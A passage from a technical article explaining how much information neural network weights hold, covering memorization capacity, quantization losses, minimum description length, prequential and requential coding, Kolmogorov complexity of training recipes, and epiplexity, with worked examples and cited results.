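The estimates also don't follow directly from a capacity of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter. If each answer takes about 9 bits, Li's figure for a founding year, all 1,400 answers would fit into about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The test works only because the questions are a small sample of the facts a model has learned, and because open and closed models seem to learn such facts in similar proportions. A company could make a small model look much larger by training it heavily on obscure facts.

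### Capacity and content

Capacity is the maximum amount of random data that training can store in a network. A model trained on ordinary text may store much less about its individual examples and use its weights for general rules instead. The code-length measure is designed to exclude those rules, so it subtracts everything that follows from knowing how the data are generated.

Song and Ye's experiments show how a rule can replace memorized examples. Their models learned division in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock at 12. The prime 113 gives 12,656 possible problems, and the models trained on half of them. Storing those 6,328 answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. Slightly smaller models answered nearly all the problems correctly, including the half they had never seen. A table of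 all the answers would have taken about twice their capacity, so they must have learned a more compact solution. Some larger models had room to memorize the training problems but still learned the rule just as soon.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that language models trained on text memorized individual examples until they reached their capacity. When trained on even more text, the models memorized less and generalized more.

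Fine-tuning can leave nearly all of the capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold more than 4 million bits. Training on written answers raised its accuracy on new problems from 77 percent to about 95 percent, but stored only about 193 bits specific to the training problems. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy and stored about 57 such bits.

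The two training methods differed more when the researchers hid random secret codes among the examples of another task. Training on written answers stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it relies on correct guesses and the model rarely or never guessed a code. The same adapter can therefore hold very different amounts of information about its training data, depending on how it is trained.

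Li's results suggest that facts and skills also differ in how much they can be compressed. Small models have improved quickly on general benchmarks, and by one estimate the model size needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores on his questions would rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of equal size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Better training methods seem to let models represent skills in fewer bits, but they don't reduce the number of bits needed to store a random date.

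### Rounding below the capacity figure

A network whose weights are rounded to *b* bits each can hold at most *b* bits of random data per weight, whatever the rounding method. A model that has memorized 3.6 bits of random data per parameter therefore loses at least 44 percent of that data when its weights are rounded to 2 bits each.

Rounding weights can destroy stored data even when each weight keeps more bits than the capacity figure. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 2 bits per weight, but they lost about two-thirds of their facts when rounded to 4 bits per weight. According to *Bits and Memories*, a one-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits could still recite 72 percent of the passages it had memorized, but kept 96 percent of its general ability. Exact passages seem to depend on small differences between weights that rounding removes.

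A model trained on text can work with fewer bits per weight than the 3.6-bit capacity. Phi-4-mini kept about 90 percent of its question-answering score at roughly 2.26 bits per weight. If its weights had been full of random data at 3.6 bits per parameter, at least 37 percent of that data would have been lost, but answering the questions doesn't require a model's full capacity.

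## Minimum description length of a trained network

Unlike the random data in capacity experiments, ordinary data follow rules, so one can ask how many bits of weights are worth having to describe them. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, and the sender has to transmit each photograph's label. The sender can transmit a trained network first and then use its predictions to shorten the labels. If the network gives the right label a probability *p*, that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total:

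$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

Adding weights, or storing them more precisely, makes the description of the model longer and usually makes the encoding of the labels shorter. A weight reduces the total length only if it removes more bits from the labels' encoding than it adds to the model's description.

### A two-part code by hand

Sending 1,000 yes-or-no answers directly takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code first sends one parameter, the probability *p* of a yes, and then uses it to encode the answers. If 900 of the answers are yes, encoding them takes −900 log₂ *p* − 100 log₂(1 − *p*) bits. With *b* bits for the parameter, the sender can choose among 2ᵇ evenly spaced values of *p*.

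| Bits for the parameter | Best available *p* | Bits for the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 573.5 | 574.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 473.4 | 475.4 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 469.3 | 473.3 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 469.0 | 477.0 |
| 16 | 0.900 | 469.0 | 485.0 |

Four bits are the best precision for *p* here, so a 16-bit format would waste twelve. With only ten answers, nine of them yes, the best precision is one or two bits. An estimate of *p* from *n* answers is accurate only to within roughly 1/√*n*, so each additional bit needs four times as much data to justify it. The number of bits worth storing for a parameter therefore grows as ½ log₂ *n*.

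### Noisy weights

A network has too many weights to try every precision for each one. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) described a way to let training set the precision. It replaced each weight with a bell curve *Q*, and training adjusted the curve's centre and width. The network has to work with any value that is likely under the curve, so a weight whose exact value matters little ends up with a wide curve.

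Sender and receiver also share a second bell curve, the prior *P*, which describes what weights usually look like. The cost of a weight is the KL divergence of *Q* from *P*. If the curves have means *μ_Q* and *μ_P* and standard deviations *σ_Q* and *σ_P*, the cost in bits is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \log_2\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 - \sigma_P^2 + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2\ln 2}$$

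With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 ± 0.1 takes 2.8 bits to encode, and a weight of 0.5 ± 0.01 takes 6.1 bits. A weight whose distribution matches the prior takes no bits.

An imprecise number takes few bits to send, even though the sender must transmit a definite value, because the sender can use bits-back coding. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this technique to work by Wallace in 1990, and the rotation method described earlier also relies on it. Here, the sender uses bits from another message to pick a value at random from *Q*, then encodes that value with *P*. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, it can repeat the training to recover *Q* and then those bits, so they don't count towards the description length. That length is, on average, the KL divergence.

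Hinton and van Camp tested noisy weights on a small network that predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules. The network had 521 weights and was trained on 105 examples. With ordinary training, its squared error on new molecules was 97 percent of the error from always guessing the average. When training also penalized the number of bits needed to describe the weights, the error fell to 29 percent. Weight decay, a simpler method that penalizes large weights, reached 32 percent.

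But a different solution had the shortest total description. In it, nearly all the weights were equal and the network always predicted the average, which Hinton and van Camp called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their code. They avoided this solution by counting only 5 percent of the weights' description length at first and gradually raising the share.

### Prequential coding

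The sender doesn't have to send any weights at all. In prequential coding, sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first few labels without help from the network.
2. Both sides train their networks on those labels, with the same program and random seed, and so get the same weights.
3. The sender uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels.
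4. Both sides train again on everything sent so far, and repeat from step 3.

If *θₖ* stands for the weights after training on the first *k* examples, the total length is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\theta_{k-1}}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

where *xₖ* is an image and *yₖ* its label. The labels are expensive at first and become cheaper as the network learns.

This can work about as well as sending a parameter. For the 1,000 answers, both sides can estimate the probability that the next answer is yes as (yeses so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). The first answer then takes 1 bit, and all 1,000 take 474.4 bits regardless of their order, compared with 473.3 for the best two-part code in the table.

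Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared codes for the labels of two training sets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, followed by accuracy on new images. The variational code is the modern form of Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weights method.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
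|---|---|---|
| Labels sent directly | 199 | 166 |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 / 98.4% | over 428,000 / 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 / 98.4% | over 14,000 / 93.3% |
| Weights from a random subspace | over 9.28 / 90% | over 92.8 / 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 / 98.2% | 89.0 / 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 / 99.5% | 45.3 / 93.3% |

For the variational code, the text of the paper gives 24.1 and 95.5 percent on MNIST, and 61.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lengths marked "over" count only the weights, not the labels. The subspace figures are the intrinsic dimensions that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues measured, times 32 bits per number.

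Prequential coding shortens the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of their direct length. Anyone who already has the images, the training program and the seed can rebuild the trained network from those bits. Sending compressed weights instead takes more bits than sending the labels directly, so by that measure the networks would seem to have learned nothing useful.

Blier and Ollivier didn't expect the variational codes to be so much longer, because variational training minimizes description length directly and prequential coding uses ordinary training. They suggest several possible causes:

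- Training may not find the best bell curves.
- Independent bell curves may describe the good weight settings badly. If two weights can vary widely as long as their sum stays fixed, a separate curve for each has to be narrow, and the code charges for precision that isn't needed. Hinton and van Camp had already pointed out that their cost overestimates the information when the errors in different weights are correlated.
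- Even the exact Bayesian code, which averages over all weight settings and which the variational code approximates, might be longer than the prequential one.

The choice of prior is a less likely cause, because several priors gave similar results. Blier and Ollivier left the question open.

Prequential coding has its own weakness, because large networks predict badly when they have seen few examples. One of the CIFAR-10 networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Switching between models as the data arrive reduces this problem.

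Blier and Ollivier also trained a variational network on MNIST images with random labels. After training, its weights held no information, and encoding the labels with the network took as many bits as sending them directly. This is consistent with the capacity experiments. A network can memorize random labels, but each bit stored in its weights saves at most one bit in encoding the labels, so the combined length of weights and labels gets no shorter.

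### How much of the code belongs to the weights

A prequential code describes the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits needed to encode the same data with the final network's predictions from the code's total length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. For the 1,000 answers, it is 474.4 − 469.0, or 5.4 bits for one parameter.

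Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculated this area for Pythia, a family of public language models. They used checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. If the loss falls towards its limit as *D*^(−β), where *D* is the number of tokens, the area grows as *D*^(1−β), more slowly than the data. Their fit was about 600,000 × √*N* bits for *N* parameters, or 19 bits per parameter for a one-billion-parameter model and 6 for a ten-billion-parameter one. At these sizes, rounding the weights to 4 bits gives a shorter description. The fit suggests that the area gives the shorter one once models pass a size somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

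The subtraction gives a number, but it doesn't produce a file from which anyone could restore just the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on average, the difference is at least the description length of the weights under one particular code. That code gives short descriptions to weights that the same training method would often produce from the same images with other plausible labels. Nobody can write this code down for a real network, and the proof needs a condition that nobody can check directly. Even so, across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and loss on new images, compared with 0.25 for a direct estimate of the information in the weights.

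Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a valid code for the network alone that is much shorter. A prequential code pays for every unpredictable word in the training text, even though another text of the same kind would have taught the network as much. Requential coding pays only for what the network still has to learn. It uses two networks, a student that the receiver will rebuild and a teacher that only the sender has:

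1. The student generates many candidate batches of text from a shared random seed, so the receiver can generate the same ones.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student.
4. Sender and receiver both train the student on the chosen batch, and the process repeats.

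When the student already agrees with the teacher, almost any candidate works, so its number is short. For a 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens, the code took less than 4 bits per parameter, while the prequential code was longer than the full 32-bit weights. Language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter took about 1 bit per parameter, and larger models took fewer. To reach a given loss, larger models also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones.

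Nobody has produced such a file for a large model. The number of candidates the sender must search grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without encoding anything. The code also describes the student, which learned from generated text, rather than an ordinarily trained model. It gets longer as training continues, so 1 bit per parameter may be too low for the many released models that trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

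### Valleys in the loss

The ½ log₂ *n* bits for one parameter become (*d*/2) log₂ *n* for *d* parameters only if the model is regular, meaning that every change to the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks aren't regular, because many different weights can give the same function, as the examples of duplicated and rescaled neurons showed. The lowest points of the loss therefore form valleys.

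Good weights take fewer bits to specify when the loss is flat in some directions. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss rises with the squared distance from the best point. The settings with an excess loss below *ε* form a disc. Reducing *ε* to a quarter also reduces the disc's area to a quarter, so specifying a point inside it takes 2 more bits. If only the first weight affects the loss, the good settings form a strip instead. The same reduction in *ε* only halves the strip's area, so specifying a point inside it takes 1 more bit.

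Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this with the learning coefficient λ. For small *ε*, the volume *V* of good settings shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The disc has λ = 1, which is *d*/2 for two weights, and the strip has λ = ½. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that there is a two-part code in which the parameters cost about λ log *n* instead of (*d*/2) log *n*. It gives shorter names to functions that occupy more of the weight space. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can match the true probabilities perfectly, which is doubtful for language.

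The local learning coefficient is the value of λ around one particular set of trained weights. By a less formal argument, the bits per weight needed to keep the loss increase below *ε* should be about

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints throughout training, they estimated λ and found how few values each weight could take before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher λ generally needed more values per weight. Linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, but only over selected ranges of checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, which may explain part of the correlation.

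Other compression methods gave weaker results:

- With low-rank factorization, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened out late in the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight mostly followed the prediction. Noise of the same size for every weight did not, possibly because the weights themselves change in size during training.
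- Removing attention heads gave such irregular curves that Urdshals and colleagues didn't compare them with λ.

The estimates of λ are also far too low to use as bit counts, since they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. A value of 1,000 for the largest model would give less than a millionth of a bit per weight in the formula. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling method. For now, the coefficient can help rank checkpoints of one model, but it can't be used to calculate how small a file could hold the weights.

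### Compressed size and errors on new data

A short description also guarantees something about a network's performance on data it hasn't seen. There are at most 2ᴸ different files of *L* bits. If *L* is small compared with the number of training examples *n*, it is unlikely that any of those files would fit the examples by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

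for a network whose file is *L* bits long. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a 500-byte file guarantees that the error on new data is at most 15 percentage points above the training error. For a million 4-bit weights, the formula gives 480 points, which says nothing. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for large image classifiers in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). Lotfi and colleagues improved these bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) by training in a random subspace, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments, and rounding the trained numbers.

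| Data | Zhou and colleagues: size, error limit | Lotfi and colleagues: size, error limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.23 KB, 46% | 0.38 KB, 11.55% |
| ImageNet | 358 KB, 96.5% | 46.3 KB, 94.1% |

The guarantees are much weaker than the networks' actual performance. Good networks misclassify less than 1 percent of MNIST digits. On ImageNet, guessing at random among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9 percent.

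Language models posed a further problem, because the formula needs independent examples and the words in a document depend on each other. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore counts each document as one example, and gives bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be compressed to a very small size. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compressed models produced ungrammatical text. That paper counts tokens instead, with mathematics that allows for dependence between them, and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its guarantee covers only the prediction of the next token in contexts taken from the training text.

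Finzi and colleagues tightened the token bound. For a slightly smoothed version of a compressed model, it is

$$\text{loss on new tokens} \le \text{training loss} + C\ln V + (\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{L\ln 2}{D}$$

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *D* is the number of training tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They applied it to Pythia models with 4-bit weights. At 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms without Σ add about 2.0 to a training loss of around 2, while guessing would give a loss of 10.8.

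Requential coding gives the tightest of these bounds. With 1 bit per parameter instead of 4, the same terms add only about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than one for a hypothetical 4-bit model that lost nothing in rounding, and that it improved as models grew. The bound got worse when a model trained on the same 100 million tokens several times, because each pass lengthened the code without adding new data.

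### Every length depends on a code

Description lengths for the MNIST labels range from 4,100 bits to more than 8.6 million, depending on the code. Each is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible description.

A code can even give any chosen network the one-bit name "0" by making every other name slightly longer. A short description is therefore meaningful only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data, as the generalization bounds require. The description length in the noisy-weight method likewise depends on the choice of prior. The same weight near 1 takes few bits to describe under a prior centred on 1 and many under a narrow prior centred on 0.

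No procedure can find the true minimum for every network. Such a procedure would have to rule out every shorter program that might produce the same result, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones.

Lower limits on description length are available only for random data, like those in the capacity experiments. By counting the possible short programs, Blier and Ollivier calculate that for 50,000 random labels with ten possible values, the chance that any code saves more than 21 bits out of 166,000 is less than one in a million. Trained weights are not random, so counting arguments like this give no minimum for them.

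## The training recipe as a description of the weights

The training code, settings, random seed and data together make up a program that outputs a network's weights. For a large language model, the code and settings can take less than a megabyte, while the weights take gigabytes. This program can count as a much smaller description of the network than the weights themselves, depending on whether its size includes the data and how much computing time is allowed for running it.

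### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a computer that can run any program, *p* is a program and |*p*| is its length in bits. A program that can also read a second string, *y*, may need fewer bits to produce *x*, and the minimum in that case is the conditional complexity, *K(x | y)*.

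A program of a few hundred bytes can calculate the first billion binary digits of π, so their complexity is at most a few thousand bits. This is true even though the digits look random and a code based on how often each digit occurs would not shorten them.

Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A translator of a few megabytes is small compared with 16 gigabytes of weights, but it could be longer than the whole training script.

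Nobody can prove a large lower limit on the complexity of a particular file. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any fixed set of axioms there is some length *L* such that no proof can show that a particular string has a complexity above *L*. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues put *L* at no more than a few thousand in typical cases. So although nearly all 16-gigabyte files are incompressible, nobody could prove that a particular one has a complexity of even a megabyte.

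A training recipe gives an upper limit. The run starts from weights drawn with the seed, takes the examples in an order that the seed also determines, and calculates each new set of weights from the previous set and the next examples. If every calculation always gives the same result, the final weights *W* follow from the recipe and the data 𝒟:

$$K(W \mid \mathcal{D}) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{settings}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

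$$K(W) \le K(\mathcal{D}) + |\text{code}| + |\text{settings}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

The constant *c* covers the few bits that join the parts together.

### When the hardware rounds differently

On most hardware, the same calculation does not always give the same result, because the order in which numbers are added can vary and affects the rounding. In BF16, for example, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

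Training usually adds its long sums in higher-precision formats, but the last bits have the same problem. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits a sum across thousands of parallel units and can combine the parts in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training with operations whose order varies in this way produces a unique set of weights on every run, even with identical inputs.

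Most training software has a deterministic mode that removes this variation on one machine. A different chip may still add numbers in another order, round once where the first chip rounds twice, or replace very small numbers with zero. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, eliminated these differences when training a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. Their operations give the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. A single seed, 42, determines every random choice, including the order of the text. Anyone can download the data, rerun any of the 80,957 training steps and check that the result matches exactly. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimized software.

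If the original run used ordinary arithmetic, the recipe must include more information, such as a description of the chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a way to reproduce the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on a CPU, provided one knows which GPU was used.

Another option is to record how the original machine rounded. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates in a 64-bit format and rounds each result to 32 bits. A second type of GPU nearly always rounds to the same value. The exceptions are results close to a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, a machine that gets 0.4999 rounds to 0, while one that gets 0.5001 rounds to 1. The trainer records which way it rounded only in such cases, and whoever repeats the run rounds the same way.

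These records are correction bits, information about the exact weights that the code, settings, seed and data don't contain. They can easily be larger than the code. One correction bit for each of 8 billion weights would take a gigabyte. The corrections never need to exceed about 10.6 bits per weight, because at that point the sender could transmit the losslessly compressed weights instead.

An equally good model doesn't need the corrections. Differences in the last bits lead to different weights, much as a new seed would, but there is no reason to expect one set to predict text better than the other. Much coarser arithmetic is another matter. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic in most layers, and their model's loss ended about 0.2 nats per token higher than that of a BF16 version trained on the same text in the same order. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms,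 about 1.44 bits.)

### The accounts for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The weights take 16 gigabytes in BF16, and the training text takes 60 terabytes at about 4 bytes per token.

The text compresses well if the sender uses a language model's predictions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues use a formula for a model's loss in nats per token that other researchers fitted in 2022:

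$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \left(\frac{N}{4.91\times10^{7}}\right)^{-0.339} + \left(\frac{D}{1.49\times10^{9}}\right)^{-0.285}$$

For *N* = 8 billion parameters and *D* = 15 trillion tokens, this gives 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token. Encoding the whole text takes about 5.3 terabytes, including the extra bits a prequential code needs early on, while the model still predicts badly. This is a rough estimate because the formula comes from other models and other text.

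| What to send | Size |
|---|---|
| Training code, settings and seed | under 1 megabyte |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 gigabytes |
| Weights in BF16, losslessly compressed | 10.6 gigabytes |
| Weights in BF16 | 16 gigabytes |
| Training text, compressed | about 5.3 terabytes |
| Training text, raw | 60 terabytes |

A receiver who already has the training text needs less than a megabyte of additional data to rebuild the model, which is at least 16,000 times smaller than the BF16 file. If the receiver doesn't have the text, the recipe has to include it, which makes the recipe about 500 times longer than the losslessly compressed weights.

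The figures for OPEN-1B look similar on a smaller scale. Its weights take up 3.2 gigabytes. Its training loss was around 2.6 nats per token for most of the run, so its 400 billion training tokens would take up roughly 190 gigabytes when compressed with the model's own predictions, about 60 times as much as the weights.

To "have the data", the receiver needs the same documents after the same filtering. OPEN-1B's text comes from four public collections, and the builders of the two largest used trained classifiers to select web pages. A receiver with only the raw web pages would also need those classifiers, or recipes for them.

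Most of the 5.3 terabytes describe particular wordings, and the model can store only a tiny part of them. Another sample of similar text would produce a model of the same quality, which is why the requential code of Qiu and colleagues is so much shorter than a prequential one. Even the requential code grows with every training step, so part of its length may describe information that the network learned early on and that the final weights no longer contain.

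### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games, by training on games it played against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusts the network to match the results of the search and of the finished games.

The training games take very little space to describe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can carry out the training, while the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. If the computation is deterministic, the rules, the program and a seed are enough to regenerate every game and the final weights. This recipe is far shorter than the weights, and the receiver needs no data beforehand.

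An even shorter program would play perfect chess. Minimax searches every possible continuation of the game and picks the best move, assuming the opponent does the same. It needs no learned weights, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Some games have strategies that are both short and fast. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to avoid losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. They say nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance. AlphaZero is consistent with this, because its training recipe is short but slow to run, and the network that judges positions quickly takes megabytes to store.

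### The argument for counting only the code

Some people regard the size of the training code as the true size of a learned model. This view comes partly from the link between compression and learning. Jack Rae of OpenAI gave a talk, "Compression for AGI", about a hypothesis more than 70 years old that statistical models learn more when they compress their source data better (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*).

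A compressed file of the training text needn't include the weights, because in prequential coding the receiver trains an identical network while decoding the text. The file then contains only the training code and the compressed text, and the number of parameters appears only as a setting in the code. Changing that setting from 8 billion to 80 billion adds one digit. According to the formula above, it would also shorten the compressed version of the 15 trillion tokens by about 260 gigabytes. By this measure, the larger network is hardly more complex than the smaller one and explains the text better.

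People debating how AI will advance make a similar comparison, between the number of bits of source code and the number of bits in the learned model. If the code is short, a few good ideas might be enough for a large advance, but if a capable system needs a great deal of specialized code, progress should come in many smaller pieces. The size of the learned weights is weak evidence either way, because nobody writes them by hand.

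Another reason Lillicrap and Kording focus on the recipe is that people can understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but nobody can explain how the network's millions of trained weights distinguish a cat from a dog. The code is also more useful for building something new. A trained image classifier does one task, but someone who knows the learning rule, architecture and loss function can change them to train a network for another.

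But the same authors argue that most of the information in a working model comes from the world rather than the code, and that much of it is hard to compress. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No learning rule implies these facts. The code for a language model can likewise be short because the facts are in the data. AlphaZero is an exception because the rules of chess determine everything it needs to learn.

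The short scripts also rely on long libraries. A 100-line program calls software for matrix arithmetic, optimization and communication between chips, and a receiver who has only the hardware would need all of it. Including the libraries might make the code many times longer, though the total would still be small next to gigabytes of weights.

### Computing time

The more serious objection is that code length doesn't count the computation needed to run the code. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 7.2 × 10²³, operations. Using a finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Someone who receives the recipe must therefore do as much computation before using the model as the finished model would need to generate 45 trillion tokens.

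If descriptions are judged by code length alone, with no limit on running time, even absurdly slow programs count as good ones. A program could try every possible setting of the 8 billion weights and output the one with the lowest loss on the training text. It would be shorter than a real training program and would find weights at least as good, but at 16 bits per weight it would have to try 2^(128 billion) settings.

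The simplest remedy is to allow only programs that finish within *t* steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

If *t* is large enough for the training run, the recipe counts as a description of the weights. If not, the shortest known description is a compressed file of the weights.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version without a fixed cutoff, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

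$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,|p| + \log_2(\text{running time of } p)\,\}$$

In Levin's measure, each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The exhaustive search therefore adds about 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is as much as writing out the weights takes. The training run adds only log₂(7.2 × 10²³), or about 79 bits, to the length of its code. The measure thus rules out blind search as a short description, but the training recipe remains very short. Counting an enormous training run as more than 79 bits requires a strict time limit or a different measure.

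### Epiplexity

Even with a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity is low for pseudorandom strings. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string has low complexity because the generator is also short and fast, but someone who sees only the string can't predict the next bit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. It starts from the two-part code of minimum description length and allows only models *P* that run within a time limit *T*:

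$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

The epiplexity *S_T* is the length of the best model, and the time-bounded entropy *H_T* is the number of bits that remain unpredictable even with that model. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern has little of either. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proved that pseudorandom strings also have high entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

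Their experiments with cellular automata show that the recipe can reveal little about what there is to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify a rule, so all 256 rules have recipes of the same length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

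| Rule | What happened in training | Unpredictable part | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly, then stopped | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss didn't improve | High | Almost none |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide. A model without enough computation to simulate every step can still predict a good deal by learning how these patterns behave, which takes a longer program than the rule itself. In another experiment, some models could write out intermediate states. With enough computation, they suddenly did better than the others, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule step by step. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply.

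Chess has the same two kinds of solution. With unlimited time, a program needs only the rules and minimax. If the time limit is long enough for AlphaZero's training but not for minimax, the program can still use the short training recipe. It must contain the learned knowledge only when the limit is shorter than the training time. Any figure for epiplexity therefore needs a stated time limit.

Some evidence suggests that epiplexity measures something useful. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and gave a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on this format were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. For equal numbers of tokens, ordinary text had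 more epiplexity than chess games. Small images had the least, and over 99 percent of their information was random.

The estimates are much less precise than the definition. The simpler method uses the area between the learning curve and the final loss. With the formula above, it gives about 78 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly five times the size of its weights in BF16. Those weights already describe the network completely, so the estimate is far too high. Requential coding usually gives figures several times lower, but these are still upper limits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This proven lower bound grows far more slowly than their estimates for text.

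### What people design and what a system contains

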